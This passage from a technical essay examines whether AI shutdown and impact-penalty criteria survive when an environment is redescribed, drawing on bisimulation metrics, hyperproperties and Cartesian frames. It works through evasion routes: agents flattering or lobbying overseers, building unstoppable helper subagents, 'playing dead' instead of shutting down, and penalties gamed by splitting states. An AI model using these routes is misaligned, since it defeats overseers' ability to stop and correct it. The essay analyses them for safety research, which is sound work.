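| Electric | Electric | Yes | 1/2 |

In the original encoding, the probabilities factor as the definition requires, because the public's wishes don't depend on the terminal's next setting. In the new encoding, the setting and the match always change together. If they were independent, "petrol, yes" would have probability 1/4, but it never happens. No $P^I$ and $P^X$ exist for this encoding, so the indifference property is undefined. Changing the terminal while keeping "the rest" fixed would mean changing what the public wants. To keep the property, the modeller has to record the original division into terminal and rest, because isomorphism doesn't preserve it.

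Holtman also proves that the agent always acts as if its present reward function will never change. This property still holds after the renaming, because it requires only labels for the current and previous reward functions. Holtman compares its drawback to bureaucratic blindness. In one simulation, the agent stopped production one step before the upload to build extra machinery for petrol cars, and then never used the machinery.

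Indifference to the terminal's signal doesn't rule out all manipulation. In a second version of the factory, people disable the agent's petrol machinery if it ignores an upload. The agent's compensation depends on this imagined future, and for lobbying powers between 0.4 and 0.8 it lobbied even though the indifference property held. The agent also isn't indifferent to the physical terminal, which is part of $x$, so it might still take the terminal apart for spare parts.

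### Comparing runs

Many people would state the goal more directly, as "the agent does not influence the overseer's decision". No single run can show whether this is true. If the agent flatters the overseer and the overseer doesn't press the button, we also need to know whether the overseer would have pressed it without the flattery.

Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) develops a general theory of such conditions. An ordinary property, such as "the robot never enters the garage", is a set of permitted runs. A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted sets of runs, so it can require some runs to match others. The paper's main examples come from computer security, such as *noninterference*, which requires that the actions of users with secret clearance not affect what other users see.

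A more detailed model can violate a hyperproperty that a vaguer one satisfies. Suppose a vague model leaves open whether the overseer presses the button.

| Run | In the vague model | In the detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent flatters, overseer presses | Possible | Impossible |
| Agent flatters, overseer doesn't press | Possible | Possible |
| Agent doesn't flatter, overseer presses | Possible | Possible |
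| Agent doesn't flatter, overseer doesn't press | Possible | Impossible |

In the vague model, either decision is possible whatever the agent does, while in the detailed model flattery determines the decision. The detailed model is a *refinement* of the vague one, because it only removes runs. Every rule about single runs that held in the vague model still holds, but the agent can now influence the decision. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs don't depend on the secret, but one refinement of the program always outputs the secret.

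They show that refinement preserves hyperproperties that remain true whenever we remove runs. "No two runs that start alike ever look different to the overseer" is one of these, because removing runs can't create a forbidden pair. Refinement can break a condition that requires a matching run to exist, because it may remove the match. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (2019) similarly finds that, for compilers, refinement is enough for conditions of the form "for all runs", but conditions that mix "for all" with "there exists" also need a bisimulation. Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021), in *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation*, found that one-way simulation can also fail to preserve hyperproperties when runs may be infinite, and that adding a progress requirement fixes this.

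Bisimulation avoids the problem because each system must be able to match the other's steps. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) shows that, in models without probabilities, bisimilar systems have the same set of label sequences. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) describes HyperLTL, a logic for comparing runs. Whether a system satisfies a HyperLTL formula depends only on its set of label sequences. So if the model labels both the flattery and the button press, bisimilar descriptions satisfy the same HyperLTL formulas about them.

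In a probabilistic environment, the natural condition is that the overseer is equally likely to press the button whether or not the agent has flattered them. The logic in *HyperPCTL* (2018) can express this condition by comparing probabilities from two starting states. Bisimulation preserves the probability of reaching a labelled set from each starting state, so it also preserves their equality.

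In an MDP these probabilities depend on the policy, so the logic must also be able to refer to policies. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) and *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) both introduce such logics. No algorithm can check all the formulas of either logic. Ábrahám and colleagues show that checking becomes possible if we consider only policies without memory or randomness.

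If policies can't have memory, whether a safety property holds can depend on how many copies of a state the model contains. Suppose a robot starts in either a monitored or an unmonitored room, and both lead to a corridor where it can keep or break a rule. If the model has a single corridor state, a policy without memory has to act the same way there wherever the robot started. If the model has a separate copy of the corridor for each room, the policy can keep the rule after the monitored room and break it after the unmonitored one. The claim "no policy behaves differently after monitoring" is then true in the first model and false in the second, although the two are bisimilar. If policies can have memory, the claim is false in both.

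A complete ban on influence would also be a poor goal for oversight, because an overseer whose decision never depends on what the agent does can't stop the agent in response to harm. The designer has to specify which influences to exclude, for instance by allowing accurate reports but not flattery, and then label those actions separately.

### Moving the boundary

So far the overseer and the agent have been separate in every encoding. *Cartesian frames* make this separation part of the description. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) define a frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds as a triple $(A,E,\cdot)$, where $A$ contains one party's options, $E$ contains the possible states of everything else, and $a\cdot e$ is the world that results from $a$ and $e$. We can write a frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state of the environment.

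Identical rows represent options that always have the same result, and identical columns represent states that lead to the same result whichever option is chosen. Deleting the duplicates gives the *biextensional collapse* of the frame. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if their collapses are the same up to renaming. This resembles merging copies in an MDP, except that each entry in the table is a whole world rather than a single step.

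In the following frame, the overseer and a maintenance contractor form one party. They choose whether to press the stop button and whether to keep its wire connected.

| | Robot works | Robot idles |
|---|---|---|
| Press, wire connected | off | off |
| Press, wire disconnected | working | idle |
| Don't press, wire connected | working | idle |
| Don't press, wire disconnected | working | idle |

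A party can *ensure* an outcome if some row contains only that outcome. The overseer's party can ensure "off" with the top row. The other three rows are duplicates of each other, so the collapsed frame has two rows, including the top one. Adding another way to press the button, or a column for a robot that hums while it works, doesn't change whether the party can ensure "off". In general, deleting a duplicate leaves an identical row or column behind, so a party that can ensure "off" in one frame can ensure it in every equivalent frame. The worlds must distinguish "off" from "idle", which merged in the earlier case.

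Now suppose the contractor doesn't answer to the overseer. The wire is then on the other side of the boundary, although the button, wire and robot work as before.

| | Works, connected | Idles, connected | Works, disconnected | Idles, disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | off | off | working | idle |
| Don't press | working | idle | working | idle |

Neither row contains only "off", so the overseer can no longer ensure that outcome. This table has no duplicates, so it isn't equivalent to the other one.

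The two frames are still related in one direction. A *morphism* from $(A,E,\cdot)$ to $(B,F,\star)$ is a pair of functions $g:A\to B$ and $h:F\to E$ with $a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f$ for every $a$ and $f$. If row $a$ of the first frame contains only worlds in some set, then so does row $g(a)$ of the second, because every entry in row $g(a)$ also appears in row $a$. Assuming that the contractor keeps the wire connected gives a morphism from the frame where the overseer acts alone to the frame where the overseer and contractor act together. The two can therefore ensure together whatever the overseer can ensure alone. The reverse is false, because they can ensure "off" together but the overseer cannot ensure it alone.

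### Is there a correct boundary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent depends on choices like this one. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each of these conditions requires first choosing a standard, and they call the set of these choices a *reference frame*.

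For the boundary, they cite Jiang's example of a learning algorithm that uses a neural network. The agent could include the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers, and this choice can change important quantities such as the optimal policy. Modified-action MDPs involve a similar choice, since exploration noise can count as an override or as part of the environment. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues, whose method finds agents in a causal model but can give different results for different sets of variables.

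Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal, and a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with every policy. We need a further principle to exclude such goals as meaningless. We also need a standard for what counts as adaptation. A fixed rule that maps observations to actions is adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

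Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition of reference frames, and a proof, to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than they need. Several boundaries may be possible without being equally good for a given purpose. For example, someone can check whether the contractor follows the overseer's instructions, and the answer settles which of the two tables a safety analysis should use. Testing invariance requires only the weaker claim that more than one boundary is possible. The boundary is then an input to the criterion, and a modeller has to carry it through each reformulation, as they would a list of labels or a no-op.

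### Helpers outside the boundary

An agent can also exploit a fixed boundary between itself and its environment by building a second agent, or *subagent*, on the environment's side. Stuart Armstrong described this loophole for side-effect penalties such as AUP, which measure changes in what the original agent itself can achieve. The subagent pursues the task without any penalty and keeps the original agent's abilities at their baseline level, for example by restraining it whenever it would otherwise become more powerful. The original agent then incurs almost no penalty, while the subagent does as much damage as the task rewards.

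For example, suppose a building has ten lights, with one auxiliary reward for each light being on. A robot can reach two of the switches. It has the parts, for today only, to build a helper that could reach all ten but is programmed to leave the lights alone.

| Where the boundary lies | Lights within reach after building | Lights within reach after doing nothing | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
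| Around the robot | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 |
| Around the robot and its helper | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.8 |

If the helper belongs to the environment, its program is a fixed part of the transition probabilities and adds nothing to what the robot can achieve. If it belongs to the agent, its future actions are choices, and building it greatly increases the agent's ability. Merging copies doesn't help, because the two rows describe the same physical events and differ only in whose choices the penalty counts.

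The same problem affects stop buttons. An agent that plans as if nobody will ever request shutdown has no reason to make its helpers stoppable, and Holtman lists subagents without a stop button among the remaining concerns about such designs. Carey and Everitt analyse an alternative called *causal indifference*, in which the agent maximises

$$E[R^N\mid do(H=1)]+E[R^S\mid do(H=0)].$$

Here $R^N$ is the normal task reward, and $R^S$ is a penalty of $-k$ if the system fails to shut down. The agent has no reason to influence the request, because the formula sets each value of $H$ regardless of what the agent does. But it has to prepare for a request. If it builds a helper that won't stop, it incurs the penalty in the second term, so for large enough $k$ it avoids building one if it can.

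This works because Carey and Everitt define $S=0$ to mean that the system and all its subagents have shut down. If a modeller uses "off" to mean only that the robot has shut down, the penalty disappears and so does the reason to keep the helper stoppable. Under the wider definition, the modeller must decide what counts as a subagent. A copy of the robot's software on another server clearly does, but it is less obvious whether a company the robot has hired to continue its work should have to stop too.

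## Environments that are nearly but not exactly equivalent

Models of real environments are rarely exactly equivalent, because modellers have to estimate the rewards and probabilities. If two engineers each watch a robot press the same button a thousand times, one might estimate the robot's chance of reaching the garden at 0.497 and the other at 0.503, and their models would not be bisimilar. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* points out that a small difference in rewards has the same effect.

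### The bisimulation metric

Ferns and colleagues introduced a distance between states in 2004 to deal with such cases. For two states $s$ and $u$, it satisfies

$$d(s,u)=\max_a\Big(|R(s,a)-R(u,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(s,a),P(u,a)\big)\Big).$$

Here $W_d$ is the *Wasserstein distance* between two probability distributions. If we picture a distribution as piles of sand lying on the states, it is the least work that turns one arrangement into the other, where moving a unit of sand from $x$ to $y$ costs $d(x,y)$:

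$$W_d(P,Q)=\min_\lambda\sum_{x,y}\lambda(x,y)\,d(x,y).$$

The minimum is over all plans $\lambda$ that turn $P$ into $Q$, and $\lambda(x,y)$ is the amount moved from $x$ to $y$. Two states are therefore close if every action brings similar rewards in both and leads, with similar probabilities, to states that are also close.

The definition is circular, but we can start with every distance at zero and apply the formula repeatedly. Each round shrinks the remaining error by a factor of $\gamma$, so the distances converge to a unique solution. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that this distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. The distance is slow to compute because the worst-case time for a single Wasserstein distance grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of states.

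For example, suppose the garden gives a reward of 1 per step, the garage gives none and $\gamma=0.9$. The distance between the garden and the garage is $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. Two halls lead to the garden with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51, and otherwise to the garage. Matching the two distributions means moving 0.01 of the probability over a distance of 10, so the halls are $0.9\times0.01\times10=0.09$ apart. Their optimal values, 4.5 and 4.59, also differ by 0.09.

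In general, the distance is an upper limit on the difference in optimal values:

$$|V^*(s)-V^*(u)|\le d(s,u).$$

The limit can be much larger than the true difference in value. Suppose button 1 leads to the garden from one hall, but only button 2 leads there from another. The halls have the same value, but they are far apart under the metric because it compares actions that have the same name.

Many papers weight the reward term by $1-\gamma$, which multiplies every distance by $1-\gamma$. The garden and the garage are then 1 apart, and values can differ by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) uses this version and links it to planning against an opponent who chooses the transition probabilities within set limits. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extends the bound on value differences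 to agents that don't discount, as long as their total reward is finite or they maximise average reward.

### From states to whole environments

The same formula works for states in two different MDPs if each reward and probability comes from the state's own MDP. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the same kind of induction as for exact equivalence to prove that the limit on value differences still holds. The distance between two whole environments can then be defined as the largest distance from any state in either environment to its nearest counterpart in the other. This is the *Hausdorff distance* $d_H$, which Jinhua Song and co-authors applied to MDPs in 2016.

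The distance between the five-state and ten-state houses is zero because every bay has an exact counterpart in the garage. Splitting states into copies therefore never affects this distance, but changing the units of reward does. If the reward per step in the garden is 1 in one model and 2 in another, the two gardens are as far apart as the garden and the garage in the first model, although the agent should behave identically in both models. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest rescaling the rewards to bring the two environments as close together as possible.

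### When shutdown survives a small change

Gunter and colleagues use this distance to ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment would also do so in a similar one. A policy is *ε-optimal* if its value in every state is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. An environment is *(N, ε)-safe* if every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state within $N$ steps on average from any starting state. The criterion covers all ε-optimal policies, so a designer doesn't have to know which of them training will produce.

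They prove that for every $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe environment $\mathcal M$ there is a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 such that any environment $\mathcal M'$ with $d_H(\mathcal M,\mathcal M')<\delta$ is $(N+1,\varepsilon/2)$-safe, provided that the safe states of $\mathcal M'$ are *isolated*. This means that each safe state is more than $\sqrt\delta$ away from every unsafe state. The extra step and the halving of $\varepsilon$ are chosen for convenience. Any smaller losses would also work, but they would require a smaller $\delta$.

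The proof begins by merging bisimilar states in $\mathcal M$. A finite number of classes remains, so there is a smallest distance between them. If $\delta$ is less than half that distance, each state of $\mathcal M'$ is close to exactly one class. Values in the two environments are also close, so a policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best in $\mathcal M'$ corresponds to one within $\varepsilon$ of the best in $\mathcal M$.

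The last step is to compare how long the two policies take to shut down. Suppose states are at least 0.01 apart, and the probability moved in the rearrangement, multiplied by the distance it moves, totals less than 0.0001. Then less than 0.01 of the probability moves. So if the distance between the environments is small, their transition probabilities are nearly equal. The average time to shutdown, if finite, varies smoothly with these probabilities, so a small enough change adds less than one step.

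The merging step has a gap because a policy can act differently in copies of the same state, and so use them as memory. Suppose a robot can finish its job, which earns 1 and switches it off, or wait, which earns nothing. The model has two copies of the working state, and waiting in either one leads to the second. With $\gamma=0.9$, a robot that starts in the first copy, waits there and finishes in the second earns 0.9, only 0.1 less than the optimum. The proof replaces this policy with one that acts in both copies as the robot did in the first, where finishing takes longer, and assumes that the new policy is still nearly optimal. But the new policy waits forever and earns nothing. The problem disappears if the agent acts the same way in all copies of a state.

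### Playing dead, with numbers

The "playing dead" state mentioned earlier, which looks almost like shutdown but has a way out, shows why the safe states must be isolated. Suppose a robot earns 1 for finishing a job and then switches off for good. In a modified environment, finishing the job instead leads to a state where the robot lies still. Pressing a certain button there earns it 0.001 per step and gives it a 0.001 chance per step of getting back to work, so it stays for 1,000 steps on average before doing the job again.

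| With $\gamma=0.9$ | Original environment | Modified environment |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the state after the job | 0 | 0.019 |
| Value of the working state | 1 | 1.017 |
| Average steps to shutdown, best policy | 1 | It never shuts down |

With the reward term weighted by $1-\gamma$, the two environments are 0.0019 apart, compared with 0.1 between working and being off in the original. The general formula of Gunter and colleagues gives an upper bound of $\delta/(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)$, or 0.0099, where $\delta$ now stands for the escape probability. In their construction, the reward for pressing the button is also $\delta$. Dividing both the reward and the escape probability by ten reduces the distance by a factor of about ten, but the best policy still never shuts down.

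This is partly because every route to real shutdown now leads to the playing-dead state instead. If we keep a real off switch as an alternative, a robot that uses it loses only 0.017, so with $\varepsilon=0.05$ some near-optimal policies shut down and others never do. The environment still isn't safe, because the definition covers every near-optimal policy. A more patient robot would have a stronger reason to avoid the switch. With $\gamma=0.999$ the weighted distance is still about 0.002, but the playing-dead state is worth 2.0, twice the reward for the job.

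A modeller could also set the distance between any two states with different labels to 1. The playing-dead state would then be far from "off", so the modified environment would no longer misleadingly count as close to the original, and the theorem would not apply to it. With either choice of distance, a designer who wants to use the theorem has to know the deployment environment well enough to rule out such a state.

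### How small is small enough?

Gunter and colleagues warn that the permitted change may be too small to be useful. When shutdown is slower, its timing is more sensitive to small changes in the probability of staying active. If a robot stays active with probability 0.9 at each step, it shuts down after 10 steps on average, and raising this probability by 0.009 adds about one step. If the probability is 0.999, it shuts down after 1,000 steps on average, and raising the probability by 0.000001 adds about one step.

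Some environments that few people would call safe also meet the definition. If we add a 0.001 chance of shutdown to every action in any environment, the agent shuts down within 1,000 steps on average, whatever its policy. The modified environment is therefore $(1000,\varepsilon)$-safe for every $\varepsilon$. Gunter and colleagues make this point, and add that an agent may resist shutdown for a while and still satisfy the definition. Such an agent could do a lot of damage in 1,000 steps.

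A language model gives almost every output some probability, so requiring it to reach shutdown with certainty may be too strict in practice. Comparing large environments is also slow. If both have the same number of states, the worst-case time grows slightly faster than the fifth power of that number. Without randomness, it grows only with the square.

The same tiny probability can thus change a verdict from safe to unsafe, or the reverse, while barely changing the values. A 0.001 chance of escape per step hardly affects the next ten steps, and discounting makes later steps count for little in the value. But a rule about whether the agent *ever* escapes gives all steps equal weight. Over unlimited time, even a tiny chance per step makes escape certain, so the probability of eventual escape jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as escape is possible.

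A deadline removes this kind of jump for a fixed policy. If a new description shifts at most 0.001 of the probability at each step, the chance of any labelled event within ten steps changes by at most 0.01. The answer to a yes-or-no rule such as "off within ten steps with probability at least 0.9" can then change only if the original probability was close to 0.9. Designers who don't know the policy have a further problem, because a slight change in rewards can make a different policy optimal. The theorem therefore assumes safety for all policies within $\varepsilon$ of the best and concludes it only for those within $\varepsilon/2$.

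### Fixed policies such as language models

Gunter and colleagues' second theorem drops the assumption that the agent is nearly optimal. It covers a fixed policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its input. For a language model, the state consists of an *embedding* (the list of numbers that represents the input inside the model) and facts about the world that the model has no access to. Each action is a *token*, a piece of text that the model can output. A small change to the prompt makes a small change to the embedding, and so to the output probabilities.

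They measure the size of a change to the environment by

$$\|\delta\mathcal M\|=\tfrac12\,|S|\,b\sum_i|\delta s_i|+\sum_{i,a,j}|\delta P(s_i,a,s_j)|,$$

where $|\delta s_i|$ is how far the embedding in state $s_i$ moves and $b$ limits how fast the policy can change. For small enough changes, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by less than $B\,\|\delta\mathcal M\|$, with

$$B=\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big)|S_{\text{safe}}|.$$

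Roughly, $\lambda$ is the share of the remaining probability that stays active from one step to the next. With one safe state and $\lambda=0.9$, $B$ is 110, so a change of size 0.0001 lowers safety by at most about one percentage point. With $\lambda=0.99$, $B$ is 10,100, and the limit for the same change is uninformative because it exceeds 100 percentage points.

Under this theorem, the probability of shutdown can fall only gradually, but it can rise suddenly, for example, when a modeller adds a small chance of shutdown to an environment that had none.

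Unlike the bisimulation metric, this measure of change depends on how many states the modeller lists. Suppose we split every state into two copies that differ only in a fact the language model never sees. This doubles the number of states, the total movement of the embeddings and the number of safe states. The part of the limit that comes from changed prompts becomes eight times as large, although the agent's behaviour and its true chance of shutting down do not change.

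This approach lets testers estimate the shutdown probability by running the model many times in a sandbox, without calculating distances between states. They can also measure how far apart the embeddings of test inputs and real inputs are. Gunter and colleagues expect this gap to grow as models become more capable, because a model that is better at distinguishing a test from real use will represent the two more differently.

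### Do learned representations merge copies?

Researchers also train neural networks to give bisimilar states similar representations. If this works, an agent should ignore details that affect neither its rewards nor its future. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a network called VIBES to compress an agent's history into a short code. The code has to predict the reward and the next code as well as the full history would, but doesn't have to reproduce the camera image.

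One of their tests used exactly equivalent situations. They took 10 movement sequences of a simulated arm reaching for a target and showed each in front of 10 background videos, which affected neither the movement nor the reward. In a two-dimensional map of the network's codes, changing the video barely moved the points, while changing the sequence moved them clearly. The network also gave similar codes to situations that differed only by a rotation of the arm and target together, which are also equivalent because the same joint movements have the same effect in both.

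Freed and colleagues also measured the effect of backgrounds in another test. A simulated robot arm lifted a cube or turned a tap in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. For each camera frame, they found the five frames from other episodes with the most similar codes and counted how often these shared its background. They compared VIBES with DreamerV3, which, unlike VIBES, learns to reconstruct images.

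| Task | VIBES | DreamerV3 | Expected if the background had no influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 8.0% | 40.9% | 1.1% |
| Turning a tap | 5.6% | 41.0% | 1.1% |

VIBES ignores most of the background but not all of it, since its figures are still five to seven times chance level. The frames in this comparison come from different episodes, so they show similar situations, not exact copies. Freed and colleagues prove that a perfect solution to their training problem would group histories by a bisimulation, but their network cannot reach one because it adds a little noise to each code. Even a perfect solution could keep the background, because treating every history as different is also a bisimulation. Training favors discarding the background because the code has limited capacity.

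Deep bisimulation, an older method, did worse with exact copies. It trains a network so that distances between codes match an estimated bisimulation metric. Bastankhah and colleagues tested it with an agent in a maze, adding five noise readings that had no effect on movement or reward. The codes mostly ignored the noise when it was independent from step to step, but became much more sensitive to it when each reading resembled the previous one.

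Bastankhah and colleagues trace this to the part of the method that predicts the next code. It can predict correlated noise, so two states with the same position but different noise appear to have different futures. Background videos are also correlated over time. In Freed and colleagues' comparison of 11 methods on tasks with such videos, deep bisimulation had the lowest average score, 68, and VIBES had the highest, 701. The failure therefore seems to come from how the older method approximates bisimulation, not from the goal of merging copies.

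Successfully merging states can also create a safety risk. When Bastankhah and colleagues changed the reward so that it depended only on the agent's horizontal position, the codes became much less sensitive to its vertical position. Freed and colleagues likewise list dependence on a single reward function as a limitation of VIBES. If "off" and "idle" bring the same reward forever, neither training method favors giving them different codes, and a safety monitor that reads the codes might fail to distinguish them.

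### Do language-model agents act alike in equivalent situations?

Tests of language-model agents vary in how equivalent their situations are. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks in which an agent has to favour one of two conflicting values, such as loyalty and fairness. In one comparison, four models received matched items both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out with tools. The same model often showed very different priorities in the two formats.

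This is evidence against predicting an agent's behavior from a questionnaire, but the two formats are not equivalent environments. A multiple-choice question ends after one answer, while a task involves many actions and feedback from each. The conflict in the tasks was also implicit and emerged only as the agent worked. An agent could respond identically in all bisimilar situations and still give different results on these two formats.

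A second experiment comes closer to a change of description. Dong and colleagues ran three models on the same tasks in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. They scored each value on a ten-point scale. A model's highest and lowest scores for the same value across harnesses differed by more than 1 point in 74% of 93 cases and by more than 2 points in 26%. The effect also depended on the model. Moving from a basic harness to Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67.

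These shifts would be failures of invariance if harnesses only renamed tools and reworded instructions, but harnesses can also differ in what they let an agent do or remember, which changes the environment itself. The shifts also include ordinary variation between runs, so we can't attribute them entirely to the harness.

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, measure this ordinary variation with a distance adapted from bisimulation metrics. They start two independent runs from the same state $s$ and compare the actions $a_t$ and $a'_t$ at each step:

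$$U(s,s)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,d(a_t,a'_t)\Big].$$

A language model scores each pair of actions as 0 if they mean the same, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The actions are paired at random, so an agent that goes left or right with equal probability will disagree with itself half the time. If $U(s,s)$ is 0.1, at least 80% of the agent's choices in $s$ have the same meaning. Under the ordinary bisimulation metric, by contrast, the distance from a state to itself is always zero, because the Wasserstein distance uses the pairing of outcomes that minimizes the average distance.

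Abichandani and colleagues then used a learned version of this measure during training to reward consistency. They tested each model eight times on each of eight tasks. On ToolSandbox, a set of tool-use tasks, the inconsistency of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 0.672 to 0.317. On τ²-bench, where the agent handles airline customers over many turns, it stayed at about 0.87. On one τ²-bench task, the trained model failed more consistently, and its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125.

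This study pairs identical situations, so its results show how stable an agent is but not whether it responds to irrelevant changes in description. To test that, a researcher could write two bisimilar versions of a task, for instance by renaming the tools or splitting a database record into copies, and compare the disagreement between versions with the disagreement within each version. The study's results provide the baseline for this comparison. For the untrained model on ToolSandbox, repeated runs of the same version already give a score of 0.672, so only a clearly higher score between versions would show that the description mattered.

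## Arguments for and against requiring invariance

If an agent acts differently in two bisimilar versions of a task, this is a fault only if the agent ought to treat equivalent descriptions alike. The same is true of a safety criterion that judges the two versions differently. For example, someone could defend a penalty that changes when a modeller divides a garage into bays, even though the change may look like a defect.

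### Notation and loopholes

The simplest argument for requiring invariance is that the choice of notation doesn't change the world. Going through the right door either endangers something or doesn't, however the parking bays are numbered. If a criterion permits going through the door under one description and forbids it under another, at least one verdict is wrong, and the criterion gives no way to tell which. The closest published statement of this view for safety criteria is Turner's 2018 demand that an impact measure not depend on ontology, although Turner later stopped endorsing the list that contained it.

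A developer can also exploit a criterion that depends on the description. Suppose a regulator allows any action with a relative reachability penalty below 0.05. In the house with the garden and the garage, the right door's penalty is 3/5 if the garage is one state and $3/(n+4)$ if the robot can choose among $n$ bays. A developer who lists 57 bays lowers the penalty to 3/61, or about 0.049, and passes without changing the robot or the house. This can also happen without anyone intending it. If an agent learns its own model and its training favours low penalties, it may learn a model that splits its intended destinations into many states. No one seems to have published this argument, but it follows directly from the formula.

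### Two drawings of one game

Game theorists have debated a similar requirement for forty years. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Many games have several equilibria, some of them implausible. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, asked which equilibria are self-enforcing and listed three conditions that seemed necessary: backwards induction, iterated dominance and invariance. Invariance here means, roughly, that the solution depends on the players' strategies and payoffs, with duplicate strategies merged, and not on which tree of moves represents the game.

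For example, suppose Ann can leave, or stay and pick option M or B. If she stays, Ben picks L or R without seeing her choice. Each cell gives Ann's payoff and then Ben's.

| | Ben picks L | Ben picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Ann leaves | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Ann stays and picks M | 6, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Ann stays and picks B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Ann chooses among all three options in a single move, in one equilibrium she leaves because Ben would pick R. Ben's plan makes sense if he believes Ann would have picked B had she stayed. The game can also be drawn so that Ann first decides whether to stay and then picks M or B. Once she has stayed, M is better for her than B whatever Ben does. Ben should therefore expect M and pick L, so Ann should stay and get 6.

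A test of whether each move is sensible when a player reaches it accepts Ann's choice to leave in the first drawing but rejects it in the second. The second drawing differs only in having an extra copy of "leave", because Ann can leave while planning to pick M or while planning to pick B. An invariant solution must give the same answer for both drawings.

Theorists still use invariance to help select equilibria. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) has two invariance axioms, which require that adding strategically irrelevant strategies or players does not change the solutions. Together with a backward induction axiom, they imply that in almost all games in tree form, a solution must come from the outcomes that are stable in a precise sense.

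The precedent from game theory applies only partly to safety criteria. A game's payoffs are supposed to include everything the players care about, so merging strategies with identical payoffs loses nothing that matters to them. But an MDP's labels include only what its modeller thought of, so a reformulation that preserves the labels may still remove a difference that is relevant to safety.

### Small worlds

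Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, says there is no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same consequences in every state, which is the rule for merging duplicate buttons. But someone must first decide what the states and consequences are. Ideally, a person would choose a plan for their whole life with every possibility in view, which Savage calls a decision in the "grand world". Since nobody can do this, people make decisions in "small worlds" that leave things out.

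In one of Savage's examples, Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. How much Jones will enjoy the convertible depends on whether a long holiday somewhere warm works out, so owning it is a definite consequence in the small world but a gamble in the grand world.

This can distort probabilities. Let $g$ and $h$ be two prizes, with $h$ the better one, and let $P(B)$ be the grand-world probability of an event $B$. Someone who treats the prizes as definite and infers probabilities from a person's choices will get

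$$Q(B)=\frac{E(h-g\mid B)\,P(B)}{E(h-g)}.$$

Suppose the holiday has probability 1/2. To Jones, the convertible is worth 3 with the holiday and 1 without it, and no car is worth 0. Then $Q$ for the holiday is $(3\times\tfrac12)/2$, or 3/4. If Jones used this figure to evaluate a bet that wins \$60 if the holiday happens and loses \$100 otherwise, the bet would seem to gain \$20 on average, when with the correct probability it loses \$20 on average.

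Savage thought people were unlikely to make this mistake, but he couldn't find a practical test for it and considered the difficulty "ground for caution". He also had no general rule for choosing small worlds and regarded the choice as a matter of judgement and experience. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that an act that ranks best in a small world might not rank best under a more detailed description. They cite James Joyce's 1999 work on what happens when someone refines a decision problem by dividing its possibilities more finely.

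Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that a theory of rational choice must give the same answer however finely one divides the possibilities. Richard Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of a prospect $X$ has this property:

$$\text{des}(X)=\sum_i \text{prob}(E_i\mid X)\,\text{des}(X\,\&\,E_i),$$

where the $E_i$ can be any list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If we divide only by whether the holiday happens, the convertible is worth $\tfrac12\times3+\tfrac12\times1=2$. Now suppose the holiday might be sunny, with probability 0.3 and a value of 4, or rainy, with probability 0.2 and a value of 1.5. The total is $1.2+0.3+0.5$, which is still 2, because the coarse value of 3 was already the average of the two finer ones.

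Savage's formula is guaranteed to be correct only if each outcome specifies everything the agent cares about. Joyce says partition invariance is "not an optional virtue", because a theory without it can't be applied to the decisions people face.

This may be the best argument for requiring safety criteria to be invariant. Nobody will write a complete model of a real house, so a criterion that is right only in the complete model is useless. Joyce's requirement is also more demanding than invariance under bisimulation, because it also covers dividing a possibility into cases with different values, such as sunny and rainy holidays. Relative reachability fails even the easier test of splitting a state into copies.

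### Goals that outlive their model

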